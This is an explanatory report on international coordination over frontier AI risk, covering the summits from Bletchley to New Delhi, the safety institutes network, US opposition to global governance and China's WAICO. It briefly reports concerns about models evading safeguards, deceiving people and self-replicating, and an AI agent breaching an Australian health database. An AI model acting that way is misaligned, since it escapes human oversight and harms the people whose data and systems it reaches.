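# International coordination on frontier AI risk: national positions and proposals for an international AI agency

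## What states would coordinate on, and where they meet

International coordination on frontier AI means governments acting together on the risks of the most capable AI systems, whether by sharing research, agreeing on rules or setting up a common institution. Governments held their first summit on the subject in November 2023, and three years later they still disagree about whether and how to coordinate. Some want each state to manage the risks alone, and some want agreements between states. Others want an international AI agency, a standing intergovernmental body that might set standards, test models, check compliance or convene states in an emergency.

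"Frontier AI" covers the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that developers build on them. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries and the European Union referred to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" and included narrower systems capable of similar harm. A frontier model from 2023 is unremarkable now, so a rule meant only for the frontier needs a measurable threshold, and someone has to keep updating it.

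### The dangers governments name

Three dangers recur in the texts that governments have signed. One is loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. At Bletchley, governments put this mildly, as a matter of "alignment with human intent", meaning whether a system pursues what people want from it. Six months later in Seoul, ministers wrote more concretely of models that might get round safeguards, deceive people, or copy and adapt themselves without human approval. Their statement is included in the Australian Government's edition of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

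Misuse is the risk that someone uses a working model to cause harm. The Seoul ministers worried about models that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, obtaining or using chemical or biological weapons. The phrase leaves out what governments themselves might do with AI. The Bletchley governments had already named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern.

Wide social disruption is the vaguest of the three dangers and includes job losses, floods of false information and the concentration of power in a few firms. It was discussed most fully at the Paris summit of February 2025, whose closing statement dealt with labour markets, market concentration and "information integrity" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). It is also the danger least tied to frontier models, since older and cheaper ones can produce false news too.

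Frontier AI risk is an international question because companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the strongest models, but people everywhere use them and are harmed by them. A company can train a model in one country, run it in several others and sell access almost anywhere. If it releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, nobody can recall the copies. The governments of countries such as Kenya and Norway have no authority over the training, yet their hospitals and power grids are exposed to the resulting models. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada, concludes that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone.

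The world may not need a new institution. If two countries host nearly all of the leading developers, strict laws in those two would protect many people elsewhere even without an international agency. But neither country can be sure the other will pass such laws, and each may fear holding back its own companies while its rival's carry on. The case for coordination looks strongest for loss of control and the gravest kinds of misuse, because an engineered pathogen or a system beyond anyone's control would not stop at a border. It is weaker for unemployment, which a government can largely deal with through its own tax and labour law.

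### A ladder of coordination

"Coordination" can mean anything from reading the same report to halting the same research. It helps to set the possibilities out as a ladder, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Shared science. Governments sponsor a common assessment of what AI can do and how it can go wrong. No one has to change a policy.
2. Incident reporting. States tell one another when a model causes serious harm or slips its restrictions. This may cost them some embarrassment, and some commercial or security secrets.
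3. Common tests. Official testers agree on how to measure a dangerous ability, so that a result from Tokyo can stand beside one from London. A bad result does not yet oblige anybody to act.
4. Binding standards. States undertake, in law, to make developers do certain things, such as testing a model before release or guarding it against theft. Each state still polices its own companies.
5. Inspection. Outsiders, from another state or from an agency, check that the policing is real. This is the most intrusive form of verification, the general name for the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it.
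6. Limits on development. States agree that nobody will train or release models beyond some line, either for good or until they have met certain conditions.

These steps are ordered by how much freedom of action a state gives up. States could take them in a different order or skip some, but the more demanding steps rely on the less demanding ones. A standard requiring that no model be able to do X can't be applied until testers agree on how to measure X. States could adopt a limit on development without inspection, but each would then have to trust its rivals to comply.

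People who propose an international AI agency usually cite an existing body as a model, and the functions of these bodies range from assessing research to inspecting states. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published climate research in reports whose summaries governments approve line by line; it does no research of its own and makes no rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopts safety standards for civil aviation, which member states carry out through their own laws, and audits how well they do so. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civil nuclear power and sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material into weapons. For most countries, the limit that IAEA inspectors check comes from a separate treaty, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, rather than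 from the agency itself.

Member states of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, pool money to build and run particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone. CERN does not fit on the ladder because it is a model for joint research, not for restraining anyone. It still has admirers in AI policy. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions a plan by Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, for a European AI research council modelled on CERN.

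### The summits, from Bletchley to Delhi

Governments reached most of their common agreements on frontier AI at four summits. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held the first at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. The United States, China, India and the European Union joined its declaration, and New Zealand added its name a year later. The governments acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to cooperate through existing forums, while accepting that national approaches would differ. The declaration imposed no duties, but the summit also produced more lasting results. A government statement to the UK Parliament listed a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The report became the International AI Safety Report, the closest equivalent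 for frontier AI to the IPCC's assessments.

South Korea and Britain chaired the second summit, in Seoul, on 21–22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration on the first day, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement on the second. Of the summits in the series, Seoul went furthest toward the stronger forms of coordination. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and wanted proposals ready for the next summit. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, sixteen companies, including American and Chinese ones, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which they would publish how they measure the risks of their models. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, described the companies' part as setting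 "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models". That resembles a limit on development, except that each company would set its own. China took part in the talks but signed neither government text.

The agenda was already widening in Seoul, where "innovation" and "inclusivity" were goals equal to safety. The change was clear in Paris on 10–11 February 2025, where the hosts named the meeting the AI Action Summit. The summit's statement opened with access to AI, digital divides, work and energy use. It contained no thresholds, and its one short paragraph on safety praised the earlier summits. Fifty-eight states signed, including China and India, along with the EU and the African Union Commission.

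The United States and Britain did not sign the declaration, and they gave different reasons. JD Vance, the American vice president, told the delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Shivaram, 2025, *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*). He also warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. Britain objected that the text offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided the harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

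It is hard to know whether that was the real reason. Downing Street denied following Washington, but the BBC quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, as finding it difficult to see what the government disagreed with in the statement. RUSI suggested, more charitably, that Britain might be defending the legacy of Bletchley. That is at least possible, because some of the loudest critics of the Paris text also thought it too weak. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign something so vague, as the think tank CSIS recorded in *France's AI Action Summit*.

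India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in what *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) calls the Global South. The declaration, which the Embassy of India in Belgrade posted as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), is about spreading the benefits of AI, and covers affordable access, skills, science and energy efficiency. Its passage on "secure and trusted AI" favours industry-led measures. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "safety", "frontier" or "risk". The United States and Britain returned as signatories, and China and Russia also signed. *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (IANS, 2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined late, bringing the total to 91 countries and organisations by 24 February.

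| Summit text | Date | Who joined | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU at the summit | yes | yes | yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | yes | yes | no |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | no | no | yes |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | yes | yes | yes |

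The table partly supports the view that hosts traded content for signatures. But the later hosts also set out to gather far more countries, and some governments, such as Bangladesh's, may sincerely care more about getting AI than about restraining it. The table also shows that the United States and China can sign the same statement. They have done so twice, though they accepted no binding duty either time.

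### The network of safety institutes

Government AI safety institutes kept working while national leaders turned to other subjects. In a statement annexed to the Seoul Declaration, the leaders had said they wanted a network of public institutes to advance the science of AI safety. The network began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, the date of its mission statement, which the Government of Canada published as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member, although most frontier developers work either there or in the United States.

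In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to evolving priorities. MLex, a trade publication, ran the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). Two leading members, Britain and the United States, had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes, which are now the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

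The network's work seems to have changed less than its label. In July 2026 it met in Seoul and completed its first joint guidance, which AISI summarised in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how independent testers should choose benchmarks, keep conditions equal so that scores are comparable, and carry out "capability elicitation", which means getting a model to show the most it can do. If testers in one country give a model better tools or more attempts than testers in another, the same model can look dangerous in the first and harmless in the second.

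Even friendly testers can't share everything. In a companion piece, the Canadian institute argued for as much transparency as possible, but would withhold sensitive test material on weapons and cyberattacks because it could help an attacker or leak into the next model's training data. The guidance is also only advisory. The network's cooperation extends to common tests, but it has no mechanism for delaying a model's release if the model fails one.

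Safety returned to leaders' agenda in the autumn of 2026, after AI systems broke into real computer systems. On 21 September Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. Its first listed supporters came from twenty countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and from the European Commission. In November a smaller group signed the Paris Declaration on common testing.

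The Call for Control seeks much closer coordination than anything from Paris or Delhi. Its signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask members of the United Nations to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. The Seoul leaders had already listed incident monitoring among the steps their cooperation "may include", but more than two years later shared reporting was still a request. The Call does not include limits on development, and neither the United States nor China was on the first list of signatories.

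## The United States: national control and no global authority

On 22 September 2026, the day after Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI. *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the line from the White House's text of the speech. In the same sentence, Trump renamed the technology "Super Intelligence". The administration uses that name for all AI, while most researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI that far exceeds human abilities across most fields. A week later, an executive order told federal agencies to adopt the new term but did not change the legal definition of AI, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). Other governments have not adopted the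 term. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that the leaders who spoke after Trump continued to say "artificial intelligence".

### What the administration rejects

The UN Security Council debated AI on 24 September 2025. The United Nations transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), records Secretary-General António Guterres's call for "coherent global regulatory frameworks". Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, told the Council that countries that distrust each other need agreements they can verify. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke for the United States and rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise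 and Perils of AI*.

Kratsios told the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that the administration had "now said many times" that it rejected global governance of AI. According to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), his reason was that AI cannot bring a brighter future if it is subject to bureaucracies and central control.

On 23 September 2026 Kratsios returned to the Security Council for its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. He warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

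The word "drift" implies that dialogue is acceptable as long as it goes no further. The administration did sign the New Delhi Declaration, whose commitments are voluntary, and in the same week as the Council meeting it agreed with China to keep talking about AI and to open a channel for serious incidents.

It is less clear what counts as global governance. If the term means rules or institutions above the level of the state, it covers an agency that could order a company to stop training a model, but hardly a shared scientific assessment or a system for reporting accidents, since neither controls anybody. Yet the United States stayed out of the Call for Control, which asked UN members only to "explore" an institution (Hallas 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). In practice the administration seems to reject proposals that fall well short of "centralized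 control".

### The case for national control

Kratsios's main argument in 2026 was about accountability. The Turkish news agency Anadolu's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* reports that he told the Council that the representatives of the American people would make laws for Americans, and that other governments should do the same for their own people. This sovereignty argument has force because Americans who dislike the rules on AI can vote against the politicians who wrote them. Voters would have no such power over the director of an international agency, and some of the governments that would help choose the director never face a competitive election.

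The people a model can harm are often not represented by the government that controls it, though the argument assumes they are. On the day Kratsios spoke, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australians don't vote in American elections. Their parliament can punish OpenAI afterwards or restrict what it sells in Australia, but it has little say over how an American company trains and tests its agents. Americans are also exposed to what happens abroad. After the 2025 speech, the newsletter Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* objected that Kratsios had not explained how sovereignty would protect the United States from, for example, a pandemic caused by a bioweapon made in another country with AI's help.

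A second assumption, that an agency would override national legislatures, might be true of some agencies but not all. ICAO, to which the United States belongs, works through national laws, and Congress could accept an AI agency on similar terms. A defender of the American position could answer that a legislature wanting to depart from an agreed standard would still have to explain itself to every other member. Having to do so is a much smaller burden than losing control.

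The administration also opposes restrictions for the sake of economic growth, which it ties to national security. Trump told the General Assembly that AI would be "bigger than the industrial revolution" and refused to hold back its growth, Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats winning the AI race as an economic and national security imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. On this view, restrictions would cost money and also shrink a lead that protects America's allies, who would otherwise have to buy their AI from a less friendly supplier.

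How convincing this argument is depends on how large one thinks the danger is. If the risk of catastrophe is negligible, avoiding it justifies almost no loss of growth. Kratsios seems to think the risk is small. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* quotes his phrase "ideological fixation" about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Someone who puts the risk at even a few per cent would weigh it against growth differently. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, two of the people with most to lose from slower growth, went to the Security Council the day after Trump's speech to ask for what Roytburg calls "close to the opposite" of Trump's policy. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, thinks the fears are overblown.

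The claim about allies also assumes that they see American leadership as protection, which some doubt. At the same General Assembly, Emmanuel Macron urged states not to become "vassals" of either superpower and proposed that independent countries pool their compute (the processing power used to train and run AI) to build a model of their own.

Defenders of the policy can also argue that rivals would cheat. If the United States accepted limits and China only pretended to, American companies would fall behind and the world would be no safer. Trump told the General Assembly that the two countries are in a race, and it makes little sense to slow down in a race just because a competitor promises to do the same.

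This assumes that cheating would go unnoticed, which is a technical question about verification, and that it would benefit the cheater. Cheating on an ordinary arms limit usually does, because the side with hidden missiles gains an advantage. But a government that secretly builds an AI system it can't control endangers itself along with everyone else. The second assumption holds better for a model that is powerful but obedient. Trump also does not seem to regard every promise from Beijing as worthless, since he would then have had no reason to agree on an incident channel.

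The remaining argument is that the American government already has the powers it needs. After Amodei published an essay on 12 September asking companies to slow down, Trump replied on Truth Social that the administration had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI firms. The White House has built its legislative programme on the same idea. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, describes a plan, still only a proposal in July 2026, that would create no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws.

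Trump is right that the power exists. The Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a rare step against an American company, and Roytburg reports that the administration also stalled the release of the company's Mythos model. But a power to punish does not give companies a standard they can read in advance. In the same post, Trump singled out Amodei by name, so an executive branch with wide discretion may well use it against someone who asks for more caution.

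The argument also assumes that governments learn of incidents in time to use their powers. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the agent got in during June, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor, but a three-month delay could matter a great deal with a more dangerous system. Shared incident reporting, one of the least demanding forms of coordination, is meant to prevent such delays.

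### Pax Silica and the offer to partners

Instead of an agency, the administration offers other countries American technology and a part in producing it. It does this mainly through Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on the AI supply chain, from minerals and chips to data centres. India joined at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, where it signed the Pax Silica Declaration and a separate AI Opportunity Partnership with the United States. Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* quotes the promise of an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship". Kratsios also offered practical help in New Delhi. A new Tech Corps, modelled on the Peace Corps, would send volunteer experts to help public services abroad use AI, and developing countries could get money for infrastructure from two American finance agencies and the World Bank. The World Bank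 is an international institution, so the administration evidently does not object to such bodies when they fund AI adoption.

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic growth, unveiled the Declaration on AI Opportunity at the second Pax Silica summit in Washington on 25 June 2026. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

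Helberg also proposed an alternative for governments that want "digital sovereignty", meaning control of every layer of the technology within their own borders, which hardly any country could afford. Under "innovation sovereignty", a country counts as sovereign if it can contribute to the next breakthrough, and it relies on trusted partners for the rest. A country that makes excellent chip-making equipment, for instance, would keep making it and buy its frontier models from an American company.

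This makes reasonable economic sense, since the chip industry already works by specialisation. But "sovereignty" is an odd word for it, because a government that runs its hospitals on a foreign model depends on the company that built the model and on the government that regulates that company. Kratsios told the Security Council in 2025 that the United States would help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems", but these would rely on American infrastructure. For a partner that trusts Washington, the dependence may be worth accepting to get good technology early. At least on the terms Helberg described, Pax Silica gives that partner no right to see safety tests or to be told about accidents.

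At the same summit, Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, said he wanted to "dispel the myth of AI global governance" that he saw developing in the United Nations and in the World AI Cooperation Organization, the body that China has proposed. He argued that companies had built frontier AI and that no "state-directed rival" could keep pace with free-market countries that worked together.

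Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the attitude of nearly everyone else, including Xi Jinping. The administration has more support than that suggests on the narrower question of who should make the rules. Landau counted more than 20 countries behind the AI Opportunity initiative, about as many as first backed the Call for Control. The two counts don't measure opposing camps, because a government could want both more investment and an agency without contradiction.

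Some governments share the objection to outside authority. According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report by 尚 and 谭 (2026) for China's state news agency Xinhua, Russia's deputy ambassador told the Security Council that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control. Javier Milei of Argentina warned the General Assembly that state control over AI would give governments "the power to limit what others may create". His objection is to government control in general, so it would apply to strict American rules too.

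### Voluntary oversight at home

If national governments manage the risk alone, much depends on what the American government does. Its first large step of 2026 was a 2 June executive order under which developers may choose to give federal officials early access to their frontier models. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents it as the latest in a series of measures that began when Trump scrapped Joe Biden's "overreaching and harmful" AI policies.

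The details of the review are secret. On 9 September a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to publish the framework behind it. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), praises the administration's efforts but objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems. There is a decent case for keeping some details confidential, as Canada's safety institute has argued about test material on weapons. That would justify withholding particular tests, but not hiding who runs the review or what happens when a model does badly.

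On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. A few days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to put the Accord into practice, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

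The first firm dates followed on 3 December. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The Accord is not legally binding. A company that missed the December deadline would break a promise to the president, who could make things difficult for it, but it would not break a statute. The Force can't make up for this because it has no statutory authority either, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Stan compared this with Europe, which had ratified a treaty in May. The next president could drop the arrangement without asking Congress.

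Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). One precedent is FINRA, a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers and fines those who break them. Clayton knows this model well as a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can overrule FINRA. The model works partly because of that oversight and the federal law behind it. An AI body with neither would have to rely on its members' goodwill, and the companies would be writing standards for themselves. A similar conflict of interest arises when companies pay their own auditors, although financial audits are still useful under that arrangement.

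The Accord also applies only to the companies that signed it, and doesn't cover Chinese developers or open-weight models already in circulation. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, listed open-weight security and dialogue with China among the priorities for the Force, and the six companies can't resolve either issue alone.

The administration's reply to such criticism has two parts. Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States was already taking steps to keep progress safe and responsible, and that there were no grounds for a pause or for new global structures. Trump's remark about criminal and regulatory power implies that companies will keep voluntary promises because they know what the government could do to them. That may be right for these six companies, which all have a great deal to lose from federal action. It gives foreign governments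 no assurance, since they are not parties to the Accord and cannot enforce it.

The December deadlines show some movement in the administration's position. It began its term by removing rules, but now wants outside auditors and minimum standards, the kind of measures that supporters of the Call for Control also want companies to accept. These changes are all at the national level, however, and the administration's objection to an international authority has not changed since Kratsios stated it in 2025.

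### The break with Biden, and dissent at home

The previous administration wanted the United States to lead international work on AI safety. It joined the Bletchley and Seoul declarations and hosted the first meeting of the network of safety institutes in San Francisco. The United States held the Security Council's presidency in December 2024 and made AI a "signature event" of its month, according to the United Nations. Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the meeting and spoke about AI's potential benefits and its threat to peace and security, including cyberattacks that are more destructive and harder to trace (VOA, *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*). Britain's deputy ambassador, Kariuki, thanked the United States at the meeting for its leadership on AI governance and credited it with the first General Assembly resolution on the subject (*AI presents significant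 opportunities to support international peace and security*).

The two positions differ sharply in tone but less in commitments, since those declarations did not bind the United States to anything and neither does a General Assembly resolution. Biden went further domestically with a 2023 executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it when he returned to office. The June 2026 order restored some government access to frontier models, but on a voluntary basis.

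Open resistance to Trump's approach has centred on the states' right to regulate. According to the news site Common Dreams, Republicans in Congress tried in 2025 to add a ten-year ban on state AI laws to a large budget bill, but the Senate rejected the ban. That September Michael Baumgartner, a Republican representative from Washington state, introduced a bill for a temporary moratorium. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order meant to protect companies from what the White House calls an inconsistent and costly set of state rules.

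This dispute is domestic, and a senator who defends California's right to regulate AI may still dislike an international agency, but it bears on the sovereignty argument. Kratsios says that the people's representatives should make the rules, and state legislators are representatives too, closer to their voters than anyone in Washington. An act of Congress overriding state laws would fit his argument reasonably well, since voters also elect Congress. An executive order that works against those laws after the Senate has refused to ban them fits it much less well.

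The Constitution limits what any of these dissenters could do about an international agreement. States may not make treaties, so California could copy a foreign standard in its own law but couldn't join an agency. A president would need the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting to join one by treaty. Even a future administration that agreed with the Call for Control would therefore need votes from both parties, unless it settled for a non-binding declaration of the kind Biden and Trump have both signed.

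## China: rules through the United Nations and a new organisation in Shanghai

In September 2025, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the United Nations Security Council that the world "urgently needs" a consensus on global governance of AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). At the same meeting, Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI, by which he meant centralized control. Chinese officials use the term for rules that governments negotiate as equals, preferably at the United Nations, and they dislike outside interference at least as much as the Americans do.

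### What Beijing asks for

Xi Jinping set out the Chinese position in the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. China's ambassador to the United Nations, Fu (2025), summed it up in *Opening Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* as governance that everyone discusses and promotes, with benefits that everyone shares. That summary is vague, but in the Initiative China also specifically supported discussions, within the UN framework, on an international institution to govern AI. On paper, China was open to an agency nearly three years before Norway and Finland asked UN members to explore one. China also wanted AI to stay under human control and to be tested according to its level of risk.

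China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists two later texts in *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, its index of position papers: a Global AI Governance Action Plan of 26 July 2025 and an AI+ International Cooperation Initiative of 24 September 2025, the day Ma spoke. Most of the Action Plan's thirteen points are about spreading the technology, for instance through data centres, open-source software and training for poorer countries. On safety, Beijing proposed risk assessments, ways of responding to emergencies and sharing information about threats, and it backed the UN's new scientific panel and dialogue. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi announced the creation of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

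Fu explained the position more fully on 23 September 2026, at the Security Council meeting on frontier AI. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI, developing countries to have more say, and governments to agree soon on a global framework with broad support. He argued that every country has the right to choose its AI technology, products and services according to its own needs and the market.

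Fu also told the Council that humans must always keep the final decision. He was speaking about military AI and had just warned of arms races and miscalculation, so the remark concerns weapons more than a company losing control of a model. For AI in general, he asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to cover risks that arise within the technology as well as risks from its use. The first category could well include loss of control, though this is an inference.

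Other speakers were more specific. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report incidents, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted evaluation and verification systems that states could use. Bengio's request could fit within Fu's cross-border cooperation, but Fu did not mention verification in the reported parts of his statement.

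He discussed the UN's role again on 24 November, in a Council debate on conflict and technology. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that he also warned against "overstretching the concept of national security" and against using a technological lead to interfere in other countries' affairs.

### Legitimacy and export controls

Beijing's best argument is that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI. Fu made this argument to the Security Council in December 2024, adding that AI was not a pie for a small group to divide, according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024).

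Suppose the ten members of the safety institutes' network agreed on tests that every model had to pass before sale. A hospital in Pakistan could then buy only models that had passed, and would pay whatever the testing added to the price, but Pakistan would have had no say in what counted as safe. The rules would also fail to cover most Chinese developers, because China is outside the network and has little reason to enforce rules it did not help write.

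This argument is harder to make because the Chinese government does not answer to voters. Beijing wants equality between states, but a forum that gives each government one voice does little for people whose government ignores them. Kratsios's point about accountability has some merit here, although Pakistanis cannot vote in American or EU elections either.

A more practical worry is that nearly 200 governments could take years to agree on anything detailed, while companies release new frontier models every few months. Insisting on the UN may therefore postpone binding rules, which may suit a country whose developers are trying to catch up. Beijing could fairly reply that a quick agreement among a few governments would achieve little if the rest of the world ignored it.

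China's other grievance is export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) describes American controls on chips and model weights (the trained parameters) as intensifying. As early as July 2023, Fu's predecessor, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing others' technological progress, according to the South China Morning Post's *China hits out at ‘a certain country’*.

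In 2026, Fu added an argument about safety. He told the Council that if countries have to choose sides, technical standards will split and systems will become incompatible, which is itself a security risk. This is plausible because testers using different hardware and standards would struggle to compare results, and engineers in one bloc might never hear of a flaw that the other had found.

The controls also affect what China has to gain from restraint. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15%. A limit on training agreed today might preserve roughly that ratio. The Chinese government, with the smaller share and unable to buy the best chips, could reasonably suspect that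 talk of restraint is a way of keeping it behind.

The American chip export controls may still be justified. American officials defend them as a way to keep military technology from a rival. People who worry about frontier AI also have a reason to support them, because a few countries with large stocks of chips are easier to monitor than many. Beijing's own conduct weakens its complaint too. In 2025 it imposed export controls on rare earths, which electronics manufacturers need. It also requires foreign chatbots to satisfy Chinese regulators before they can serve the Chinese public, so it seems to treat the right to choose one's technology as belonging to governments rather than to their citizens.

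### The World AI Cooperation Organization

While pressing the case for the UN, China was also planning its own organisation, WAICO. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, where he warned of an emerging AI "monopoly", as Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reported. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presents the proposal as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide. Xi promoted WAICO in November 2025 at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea. Tanner and colleagues note that the United States skipped the leaders' part of that meeting.

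Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African states. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. Apart from China, none of the countries named here is home to a leading frontier developer.

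The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. Its members agree to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, but it is not a UN agency. According to Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), the agreement covers the organisation's structure, decision procedures and membership, and its members will work by sovereign equality, mutual respect and consultation. These principles do not specify a voting rule, which will greatly affect how much influence China has. If decisions require consensus, any member could block them, including China and smaller members such as Laos. Under majority voting, the smaller members could outvote China, while votes weighted by financial contributions would probably give China control.

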